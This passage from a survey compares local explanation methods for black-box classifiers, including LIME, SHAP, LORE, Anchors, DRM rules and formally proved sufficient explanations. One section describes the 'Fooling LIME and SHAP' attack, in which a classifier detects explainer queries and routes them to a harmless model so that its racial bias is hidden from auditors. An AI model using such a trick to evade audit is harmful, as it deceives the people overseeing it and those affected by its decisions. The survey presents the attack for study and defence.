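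loss = sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

*D* is the distance between the copy and the input *x*, and σ sets how quickly the weights shrink as *D* grows. Trying every set of *K* features would take too long, so LIME picks them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. Srinivasan and colleagues compare this to Bayesian selection, where the limit on complexity acts as the prior.

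In an example by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A conjunction cannot show evidence against the prediction it explains.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no weighted sum that fits well if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input. LIME can measure the fit on its altered copies of the input and show it to the user.

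### Sharing out the prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP uses *Shapley values*, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features and the winnings are the network's output.

Let v(S) be the network's average output when the features in a set *S* keep their values and the others vary. (Wang and colleagues maximise the same quantity in their search for sufficient conditions.) Now put the features in a random order, add them to *S* one at a time, and note how much each one changes v(S). A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With *M* features, this is

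φᵢ = sum over all sets S without feature i of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The values add up to the difference between the network's output for this input and its average output.

Shapley values average over every set S in the explanation lattice, so calculating them exactly requires v(S) for about 3 × 10^119 sets with the chemist's 397 active features. Beam search, by contrast, looks for one good set in the lattice. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so SHAP relies on approximations.

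One of them, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does but replaces LIME's distance weights. A set that keeps *s* of the *M* features gets the weight

(M − 1) / [(number of sets of size s) × s × (M − s)].

With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a set of one or nine features 70 times as much weight as a set of five. Lundberg and Lee prove that these weights produce the Shapley values and that LIME's don't. Kernel SHAP usually assumes that the features are independent, so, like LIME, it can run the network on unrealistic inputs.

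### Reading a rule off a local tree

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), a method for tabular data. LORE generates neighbours of the input with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates records and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A record gets one point if it has the desired prediction and up to one more for being close to the input, but loses a point if it is identical to the input. LORE runs the algorithm once for neighbours with the explained prediction and once for neighbours with the other prediction, so that both are well represented. It then trains a decision tree on all the neighbours.

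In one example, a model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The path through the tree gives the rule "if the applicant is at most 25, is a clerk and has an income of at most 900, refuse". LORE also finds *counterfactuals*, changes that would reverse the decision. It takes every path that leads to approval and keeps those that need the fewest changes. Here, either an income above 900 or a different job would be enough. Being over 25 wouldn't be enough on its own, so LORE leaves out the paths that require it.

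The counterfactuals show what changes would alter the prediction. A conjunction doesn't show this, because it gives no prediction once its conditions are no longer met. Some counterfactuals are useless as advice because they would require a person to become younger.

Guidotti and colleagues compared these local trees with a single tree for the whole test set, using support vector machines, random forests and neural networks as the black boxes. For the input being explained, the local tree matched the black box 94% of the time on data about reoffending and 93% on data about credit, compared with 90% and 88% for the single tree. The local trees were also shallower, with an average depth of about 5 on both datasets, compared with 12 and 6 for the single trees. But in 6% or 7% of cases the local tree gave a different answer from the black box for the input it was supposed to explain. This can't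 happen with a conjunction of active features, which always holds for that input.

The agreement scores on the neighbours were about 0.99. But LORE had trained the trees on those same neighbours, so the scores have the same weakness as the fidelities in the DRM experiments.

### Rules about arrangements

A score for each part of a picture can show that two blocks matter, but not that one must be on top of the other. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019) combines LIME with Aleph, Srinivasan's ILP system, to express such relations. LIME first finds the super-pixels that matter most to the classifier. Aleph then takes positive and negative examples and background predicates, and searches for rules that cover as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. Such a rule might be "the picture shows a tower if a red block is on top of a blue block".

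LIME-Aleph is the method most similar to the DRM rules, because both use first-order logic and need somebody to define the predicates. A DRM receives features computed before training as its inputs, while LIME-Aleph adds its predicates after training to a classifier that works with pixels.

An earlier paper, *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (2018), uses the name LIME-ALEPH for a different method, in which LIME picks out the important features in a table and Aleph learns rules for the whole model. LIME can also give weight to a column *not* having a certain value, so the rules can include conditions such as "not 3".

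### A prediction that needs two features

Suppose a network outputs 1 when P and Q are both true and 0 otherwise. The input has both features, and all four combinations of P and Q count equally as neighbours. The best weighted sum is then

−0.25 + 0.5·P + 0.5·Q.

For the input itself, this gives 0.75 instead of 1. A search for conjunctions finds "P and Q", which is right for all four neighbours.

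The Shapley values depend on how we treat a feature that isn't in *S*. If it counts as false, adding P first changes nothing, and adding P after Q raises the output from 0 to 1, so P and Q each get 0.5. If a missing feature is true half the time, the average output starts at 0.25. Adding P first raises it to 0.5, and adding P second raises it from 0.5 to 1, so each feature gets 0.375.

The next table adds a second network, which outputs 1 when at least one of P and Q is true.

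| Explanation | "P and Q" network | "P or Q" network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of P and Q in the linear fit | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Constant in the linear fit | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values, missing means false | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values, missing means true half the time | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| Shortest conjunction with a precision of 1 | "P and Q" | "P" or "Q" |

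Removing P from this input changes the first network's answer but not the second's. Yet the linear weights are the same for both networks, and so are the Shapley values if missing features are treated as false. A user who looks only at a bar chart of these numbers can't tell the networks apart.

LIME's distance weights help distinguish "P and Q" from "P or Q". Suppose each feature that differs from the input divides a neighbour's distance weight by four. The linear weights are then 0.8 each for "P and Q" and 0.2 each for "P or Q". They correctly indicate that losing one feature affects the first network much more, but they depend on the choice of σ.

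The conjunction describes the first network exactly and the second only partly. "If P, then 1" is a correct sufficient condition for the "or" network, but a user who sees only this rule won't learn that Q is also sufficient.

Schnake, Rezaei Jafaria and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, try to combine the two approaches. They extend Shapley values and related methods to score logical formulas, so "P and Q" can have its own score. They also search for the formulas that best summarise a prediction, and demonstrate the method on language, images and chemistry.

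### A sum of many small effects

Rules do badly when a prediction depends on many features that each matter a little. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant one point for each of 20 features and approves the loan at 12 or more points. An applicant has 15 of the features.

A rule that guarantees approval whatever the other features are must list 12 of the applicant's 15 features, and there are 455 such rules. With the required precision lowered to 0.95, and each of the other features true half the time, an anchor still needs nine conditions and covers one applicant in 512. There are 5,005 equally good anchors of this kind, and any one of them wrongly suggests that its nine features matter more than the other six.

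A weighted sum describes this model exactly. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Each feature the applicant has therefore gets +0.5, and each one she lacks gets −0.5. Adding these values to the average of 10 points gives 10 + 15 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 15. She can see that all the features count equally and that she has three points to spare.

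A real model produced a similar case, in which the prediction of a man's income was close to the decision boundary and the anchor needed nine conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues write that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases, although users may still apply it too widely.

### The case for scores

The strongest argument for scores is that influence often comes in degrees. Networks compute weighted sums, and reducing a sum to conditions that are either necessary or irrelevant loses information. For example, the single neuron with inputs A, B and C has a weighted sum of 2.10 when A and B are true and C is false. If each input is true half the time, the average sum is 0.525, and the Shapley values are 0.575 for A, 0.475 for B and 0.525 for C. The absence of C therefore contributes more than the presence of B, but a conjunction of active features can't mention C.

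Lundberg and Lee also give a principled reason to prefer Shapley values over other scores. They list three properties that a good set of scores should have:

- *local accuracy*: the scores and the base value add up to the network's output for the input;
- *missingness*: a feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero;
- *consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

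They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME lacks at least one, as in the "P and Q" example, where its sum is 0.75 instead of 1. No comparable theorem shows that fidelity, precision or any particular threshold is the right way to choose a rule.

The theorem applies only to explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers, so it can't show that this form is better than a rule. It also doesn't specify how to treat missing features, which is why P can be either 0.5 or 0.375.

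Score-based methods also need few predefined features. SHAP can score a numerical column such as age or sugar content directly, whereas a conjunction needs a cut-off and a DRM needs an expert's definitions. Still, no method can express what its features leave out. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", whose predictions no list of important patches can explain.

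Shapley values seem to match how people divide credit. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who won money based on the highest score among them. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so they won $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In another test, 30 people divided a sickness score between a patient's two symptoms. In both tests, people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods.

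But a fair division of credit can be a poor guide to what a model will do. The sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. Curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, although the cough's positive Shapley value suggests the score would fall. The rule "if fever and no cough, the score is 5" gives the correct result, provided that "no cough" is in the vocabulary.

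### Scope, stability and queries

The methods also differ in practical ways:

| | LIME | SHAP | LORE | Anchors | DRM rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | A weight per feature | A share of the output per feature | A rule and counterfactuals | A rule | A rule |
| Interactions | Blended into the weights | Divided among the features | Shown as joint conditions | Shown as joint conditions | Shown as joint conditions |
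| Stated scope | None beyond "nearby" | This input | Inputs that meet the conditions | Inputs that meet the conditions | Neighbours within a set distance |
| Source of variation between runs | Random copies | Random sets, unless exact | Random mixing and mutation | Random samples | Random features and tie-breaking |
| Network queries | 1,000 to 5,000 | Every set if exact, otherwise a sample | About 10,000 | Depends on how close the candidates are | One per neighbour |
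| Vocabulary | Words, patches or intervals | Any features that can be varied | Table columns | Words, patches or intervals | Definitions in first-order logic |

DRM rules need by far the fewest queries, because the search runs the network only on the few real neighbours. Extra queries add little time when the model is fast. LIME took under 3 seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, but about 10 minutes to explain one by Inception, an image network.

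Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the model than older ways of sampling Shapley values to reach the same accuracy. Lundberg and Lee found this on two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times. They also found that LIME's scores could differ a lot from the Shapley values, so more samples would not make the two methods agree.

A slightly different sample usually changes a weight only slightly, but it can push a rule across a precision threshold and change its conditions entirely. DRM rules avoid this problem once the features, neighbours and tie-breaking method are fixed.

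### Predicting what a model will do

The most direct test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the model's answers on new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a test with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations and tried to predict the model's answers for ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation and after seeing two. Each student saw LIME explanations for one of two tables of data and anchors for the other. In a second part, the students tried to predict a model's answers to 20 questions about each of two photographs.

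The students were told to predict only when very confident, and they could answer "I don't know". In the table, precision is the share of their predictions that were right, and "answered" is the share of cases in which they made a prediction.

| Task | Precision, no explanation | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
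| Income, two explanations | 54.8% | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Reoffending, one explanation | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Reoffending, two explanations | 83.1% | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| First photograph | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second photograph | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Precision was high on every task with anchors. With LIME it varied widely, and on the first photograph it was lower than with no explanation. Students also answered faster with anchors on every task, for example in 13 seconds instead of 28.5 after one explanation of the income model. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

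Including the cases the students skipped changes the comparison. After one explanation of the income model, students with LIME got about 61 of every 100 cases right and 28 wrong, while those with anchors got 43 right and none wrong. Multiplying the two columns for each of the other tasks also gives more right answers and more wrong ones for LIME. Anchors are usually the better choice when a wrong prediction does much more harm than no prediction. When it does no more harm, LIME is better on all six tasks because only the right answers count.

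The main benefit of anchors may be that they show people which inputs an explanation covers. LIME's weights have no stated boundary, so people can easily apply them to inputs they don't fit. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with simulated users on their three tables and three models. A user who applied LIME's weighted sum to every new case was right 66% to 81% of the time, compared with 93% to almost 100% for anchors. In 2026 tests by Koriche and colleagues, LIME also had lower precision than their own explanations.

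A more careful simulated user applied LIME only when it gave a probability above a threshold. With the threshold tuned to match the precision of anchors, LIME covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine combinations. Real users couldn't do this, because the tuning used the test data and the best threshold varied from 67% to 91%. The result still suggests that a LIME explanation with a well-chosen boundary could be about as useful as an anchor.

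### Tests on texts and tables

LIME and anchors both highlight a few words in a text, but not always the same ones. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares them on models so simple that the important words are known. One model rates a review as positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives "good" the highest weight and "not" and "bad" smaller, equal weights. Anchors returns only "good", which is sufficient for a positive rating but omits the model's other condition.

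Another model added 5 for "good" and subtracted 1 for "love". LIME reported both words, and Anchors again returned only "good". On three sets of reviews, Lopardo and Garreau measured how well each method found the words that contributed most to a model's score. Anchors' overlap with those words was 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on film reviews, and LIME did better overall. On the film reviews, LIME took 0.7 seconds on average and Anchors took 34.

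This measure suits LIME because it rewards ranking words, which anchors aren't meant to do. The student experiment suits anchors because it rewarded people for not answering when unsure. A user should therefore decide what the explanation is for before choosing between LIME and anchors.

Two kinds of rules can also differ greatly. Takemura and Inoue compared anchors with rules taken directly from the trees inside a model, which requires more than black-box access. They used 14 datasets, but Anchors ran out of memory on one. These are the ranges of the averages for the other 13:

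| Model and method | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, anchors | 1.6 to 4.8 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.03 to 0.61 | 4 to 36 |
| Random forest, rules from trees | 2.2 to 7.5 | 0.71 to 0.92 | 0.03 to 0.42 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Boosted trees, anchors | 1.6 to 142 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.11 | 1 to 45 |
| Boosted trees, rules from trees | 1.0 to 4.9 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.01 to 0.35 |

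The anchors had the high precision they were designed for, but those for boosted trees were often far too long to read. On Taiwanese credit data, the average anchor for boosted trees had 142 conditions and covered about 1% of cases, compared with 1.6 conditions and 61% for a random forest. Boosted trees add up many small corrections, so this may be a real example of the problem with the 20-point loan model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the anchors of Ribeiro and colleagues covered up to 28% of cases for boosted trees on other data.

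Srinivasan and colleagues did not compare their rules with LIME or Anchors, so their results don't show whether a chemist would learn more from a conjunction than from a list of weights. A fair comparison could have each method explain the same molecules, then measure how often its explanations predict the network's answers for real molecules that none of the methods has used. It should also report how often each explanation gives no prediction, because this made a large difference in the student experiment.

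### A network that hides its bias

LIME and SHAP learn about a network by feeding it altered inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe an attack in which a biased classifier looks harmless to both methods. It has three parts:

1. a biased model, which might decide on bail according to race;
2. a harmless model, which ignores race;
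3. a detector that has learned to distinguish real records from the altered ones that explainers produce.

The detector sends real people's records to the biased model and altered records to the harmless one. Real defendants get biased decisions, but LIME and SHAP mostly query the harmless model, so their explanations indicate that race doesn't matter. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for the two methods.

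Other methods that alter inputs could be vulnerable to the same trick. For tabular data, Anchors keeps some values fixed and takes the rest from another row, which may produce a record that no real person has. LORE mutates records. Methods that blur parts of a picture are probably even easier to detect.

This form of the attack doesn't work against rules scored on real training examples. The DRM search runs the network only on real molecules, so a detector would send all of them to the biased model, and a rule that fits the network's outputs would have to fit the biased model's outputs.

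This protection has limits. The developer has the training data and could program the network to behave well on those examples and badly on all others. To prevent this, an auditor would need real examples that the developer has never seen. The biased feature must also be in the vocabulary and active for the explained input. Even then, the developer could supply a relevance ordering that replaces it in the rule with a harmless feature that nearly always occurs alongside it.

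## Rules that are proved to hold

A method that samples a network's answers can miss bad behaviour on inputs it never tries, as the attack on LIME and SHAP shows. A proof that covers every possible input avoids this weakness, but it requires the network's weights, so black-box access isn't enough.

### The strictest standard

The strictest kind of sufficient condition is a set of features whose values in the explained input guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is *minimal* if removing any one feature would break the guarantee. Researchers call a minimal set a *sufficient reason*, a *prime implicant* or an *abductive explanation*.

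A rule can have perfect fidelity and still fall short of this standard. Suppose a network calls a molecule toxic if it has a nitro group, or if it has both a ring and a chlorine atom. The explained molecule has all three features, and there are three neighbours:

| Neighbour | Nitro group | Ring | Chlorine | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | toxic |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | not toxic |
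| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not toxic |

The rule "if there is a ring, the molecule is toxic" agrees with the network on all three neighbours, so its fidelity is 1.0. But the network classifies a molecule with a ring and no nitro group or chlorine as "not toxic", and none of the neighbours has that combination of features. The molecule being explained has two minimal sufficient conditions, "nitro group" and "ring and chlorine".

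Formal methods usually fix absent features as well as active ones, and sometimes must. The single neuron with inputs A, B and C outputs 1 when only B is true, but switching C on changes the output to 0. The rule "B and not C" guarantees the output, but no conjunction of active features does. Some inputs to a DRM may also have no sufficient rule of the kind that Srinivasan and colleagues search for.

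### Deleting one feature at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find a minimal set as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the explained input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask a solver whether any setting of the free features changes the prediction.
4. If one does, fix the feature again permanently. If none does, leave it free.
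5. Do the same for each of the other features.

In the toxicity example, suppose the program frees the nitro group first. The ring and the chlorine still guarantee "toxic", so the nitro group stays free. When the program also frees the ring, the solver finds a molecule with only chlorine, which isn't toxic, so the ring has to stay. The chlorine has to stay too, because a molecule with only a ring isn't toxic. The resulting rule is "ring and chlorine".

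The program needs to test each feature only once because sufficiency is *monotone* in the lattice. Adding a condition to a sufficient rule never makes it insufficient, since fixing more features leaves fewer inputs that could break the rule. Fidelity can go up or down when a condition is added. If the program finds a counterexample that forces it to keep the ring, that counterexample remains when more features are freed, so it doesn't need to test the ring again. The chemist's molecule would need 2,196 checks, one for each feature.

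A minimal set isn't always the smallest. If the program frees the ring first, it ends with one condition, "nitro group", instead of two. The order also affects how sensible an explanation looks. When Ignatiev and colleagues freed the pixels of a handwritten digit from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted of the bottom part of the picture. They got more natural-looking explanations by freeing pixels far from the centre first.

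Before the solver can answer the question in step 3, the network has to be written as constraints. A common type of unit, called a ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues write the sum as y − s, where y is the unit's output and neither number can be negative. They add an on-off variable that forces one of the two to be zero, so if the sum is −2, y is 0 and s is 2. The program then adds the values of the fixed features and requires a different class to win. If the constraints have no solution, the rule holds for every input. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) uses the same approach, with an extra on-off variable for each competing class.

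### Smallest rules and nearly certain rules

Each check in the deletion algorithm is NP-hard in general, and finding the smallest sufficient set is probably harder. A check determines whether any input breaks a given rule. Finding the smallest set requires searching for a small rule that no input breaks, which nests the check inside a second search. Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding the smallest set is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP.

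Their method for finding the smallest set learns from counterexamples. In the toxicity example it could go like this:

1. The program tries the empty rule. The solver returns a molecule with none of the three features, which isn't toxic, so a sufficient rule must fix at least one of them.
2. The program tries "ring". The solver returns a molecule with only a ring, so the rule must fix the nitro group or the chlorine.
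3. The program tries "nitro group", which meets both requirements. The solver finds no counterexample, so this is a smallest sufficient rule.

The requirements reflect a general relationship between explanations and *adversarial examples*, which are altered inputs that change the prediction. A sufficient rule has to exclude every such input by fixing at least one of the altered features. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* calls this a form of "hitting set duality".

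In the worst case, the number of rounds in the search for a smallest set grows exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev and colleagues tested this search and the deletion algorithm on 12 small datasets, with half an hour to explain all the inputs in each. The search finished on nine of them, and its rules were on average only 0.1 to 2 conditions shorter than those from the deletion algorithm.

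If a rule is allowed a few exceptions, one counterexample no longer disproves it. The program has to find what share of inputs break the rule, and exact counting is harder than looking for a single case. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues note in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* that exact counting is complete for #P, a class of counting problems powerful enough to solve every problem in the hierarchy that includes Σ₂ᵖ.

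Monotonicity is also lost, because adding a condition to a rule can lower its precision. One pass therefore no longer guarantees a minimal set. Suppose A, B and C are all true for the single neuron, and a rule needs a precision of at least 0.7 with all combinations counted equally. "A" has a precision of 3/4, but "A and C" has only 1/2. If the program tries to free B, then A, then C, it frees only C and ends with "A and B", although "A" alone would have been enough.

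### How often heuristic rules fail an exact check

Checking a finished rule takes only one call to a solver. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used this check to test Anchors and LIME. In one example, a model classes a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classes it as an amphibian. For the pit viper, the deletion algorithm gave a rule with six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

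The main experiment used boosted-tree models, not neural networks, trained on five tabular datasets. Each model had 50 trees per class, with a depth of three. LIME was set to pick as many features as a known minimal explanation contained, and the features it picked were treated as a rule. A rule failed if any possible combination of feature values met its conditions but got a different prediction.

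| Data | Anchors that failed | LIME rules that failed | Average conditions, anchors | Average conditions, minimal exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These failure rates are weaker evidence against anchors than they seem, because a single exception anywhere counts as a failure here, while an anchor only needs a precision of about 0.95. The table shows that most of the rules on four of the datasets have exceptions, but not how common those exceptions are.

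Narodytska and colleagues measured how often rules from Anchors fail for neural networks. They used binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all either −1 or 1, with about 25 neurons per layer. These networks translate exactly into logical formulas, so a program can estimate how many inputs satisfy a rule and how many of those get the explained prediction. For 300 inputs from each of three datasets, Anchors' own estimates of precision averaged about 0.99. The estimates from counting were lower by 0.13 on average for loans, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.34 for income. When the researchers counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

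Part of the gap probably arises because, for tables, Anchors takes the other values from real rows, whereas the count gives every combination equal weight, including unlikely ones such as a 20-year-old widower with a doctorate. The results therefore show that a user can't rely on the reported 0.99 for unusual people, but they don't prove that Anchors' precision estimate is wrong for realistic ones.

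*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tested anchors on three image datasets, letting each pixel outside the anchor change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for one of the datasets. Only 25% of anchors were provably sufficient on handwritten digits, 17% on traffic signs and 3% on photographs of animals and vehicles. Unusual combinations can't explain these failures, because every altered picture looked almost the same as the original. However, a solver looks for the worst possible combination of tiny changes, which ordinary camera noise would rarely produce.

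### The case against exact rules

An exact rule has to hold for every combination of values, so it is often long. In the 2018 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, minimal explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average across the 12 datasets. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, they contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500, which is too many for a person to learn much from. Each of these explanations took about 53 seconds to compute, even though the networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons.

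Proved rules are long partly because they must hold even for inputs that never occur. If the pixels outside a rule can take any brightness, they can form patterns that no pen would draw. The rule must fix enough pixels to stop all such patterns from changing the network's answer, which makes the explanation longer even for someone who only wants to know how the network treats handwriting.

An exact rule can also be correct without showing how the model recognises a class. In the pit viper example, the model gives each class a score, and the reptile score depends only on whether the animal is venomous. But the exact rule has no condition on venom. Its six conditions keep the scores of the six other classes so low that "reptile" wins even for an animal without venom.

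An exact rule has no exceptions, so a chemist knows the network's answer for any molecule that meets the rule's conditions. Whether to choose an exact rule depends on how much harm a wrong prediction would do, and on whether anyone needs to read the rule or only to apply it.

### Proofs within a distance

A weaker guarantee covers only inputs near the explained one. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines *distance-restricted explanations*, which must hold for every input within a chosen distance of the explained input, and treats unrestricted explanations as a special case. Unlike rules with high local fidelity, these explanations are proved for all possible inputs within that distance, not just those in a dataset.

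This distance restriction also allows the use of *verifiers*, programs that check whether any small change to an input can alter a network's answer. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls scalability a major limitation of exact explanations and credits the restriction with significant progress. Computing an explanation becomes about as hard as a verifier's check, except that the check must be repeated for many features.

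The next table gives the size of some of the networks and the average time per explanation. The times aren't directly comparable, because the distances, computers and images differ.

| Work | Network | Hidden units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | Two hidden layers, digits | 100 | 48 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | Seven hidden layers, digits | 1,400 | 2 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | Three-layer convolutional, photographs | 24,600 | 19 minutes |
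| De Palma and colleagues | Seven-layer convolutional, photographs | 230,000 | 1 hour 49 minutes |

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) deals with a verifier that often ran out of time before finding either a proof or a counterexample. The usual response is to keep the feature in the explanation, which is safe, but the explanation may then not be minimal. On the largest network, computing explanations this way took over seven hours per image and produced no counterexamples, though these figures come from only three images.

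They instead divide the features into three groups: those the verifier has proved can vary without changing the prediction, those with a counterexample, and those it ran out of time to decide. The program lets the undecided features vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For handwritten digits, the largest network's explanations had 457 pixels on average, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were undecided. The explanations are still very long, but a user can look at the pixels with counterexamples first.

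Bassan and colleagues speed up the proofs by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network produces ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs, so any rule proved for it also holds for the original. If a proof fails, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method reduced computing time by 36% to 56%.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. A program can't do this safely by testing each feature separately. In the toxicity example, it could free either the nitro group or the ring while the other two features stayed fixed, but freeing both would leave only chlorine, which isn't sufficient. FAME calculates how much each feature could help a competing class in the worst case and adds up these amounts. If the predicted class leads by at least 10 points and three features could reduce that lead by at most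 2, 3 and 4 points, the program can safely free all three, because 2 + 3 + 4 is less than 10.

Because these estimates are cautious, FAME may keep features that an exact verifier would free. Even so, on one traffic-sign network it found explanations with 322 features in 7 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for VeriX+, the leading earlier method. On another of the four networks, FAME's explanations were larger than VeriX+'s (333 features compared with 313), although Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently gives smaller ones. They also applied FAME to a small ResNet, and believe the resulting explanations are the first formal ones for such a complex architecture.

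All these networks are small by current standards. The largest in the table has about 17 million parameters, while Llama 3, which MAnchors explained in about a minute, has 8 billion.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

Another compromise is to tell the solver which inputs can't occur. The deletion algorithm still works, because excluding inputs doesn't affect monotonicity. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracts background knowledge from the data and uses it to rule out impossible combinations. This removes many of the counterexamples to heuristic explanations. On most of the datasets, more than 80% of SHAP's explanations, 60% of anchors and 40% of LIME's were correct, though most of the correct ones contained unnecessary features. *Hard to Explain* (2024) uses a separate test for whether an input belongs to the normal data, and ignores changes that take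 the input outside it.

A rule proved using background knowledge is guaranteed to hold only for the inputs that this knowledge allows. If the background knowledge wrongly excludes a rare but real kind of molecule, the rule may fail on it. This can happen when the knowledge is taken from data, because a combination can be missing from the data by chance.

DRMs seem well suited to exact proofs. The networks that Srinivasan and colleagues trained had at most 60 hidden units, well within the range of current verifiers, although some had more inputs than the networks in these studies. The feature definitions also provide reliable constraints. For example, a train with a long closed car must have a long car, so the solver can ignore any row that has the first feature but not the second. Before any such constraints are applied, about 420 trillion rows lie within distance 5 of the chemist's molecule.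 A solver could in principle cover them all without listing them, whereas the fidelity scores on the carcinogenicity data were based on three neighbours on average.

Beam search could also find a short rule that a solver then checks in one call. If the rule fails, the solver returns a counterexample. If that counterexample describes a molecule that could exist, the chemist learns where the rule would have misled her; otherwise, she learns which constraint is missing. To repair a failed rule automatically, Ignatiev and colleagues run the deletion algorithm on features outside the rule first, so that the new rule tends to keep the old conditions. Repairs took less than half a second on average for four of their five datasets and about eight seconds for the German credit data.
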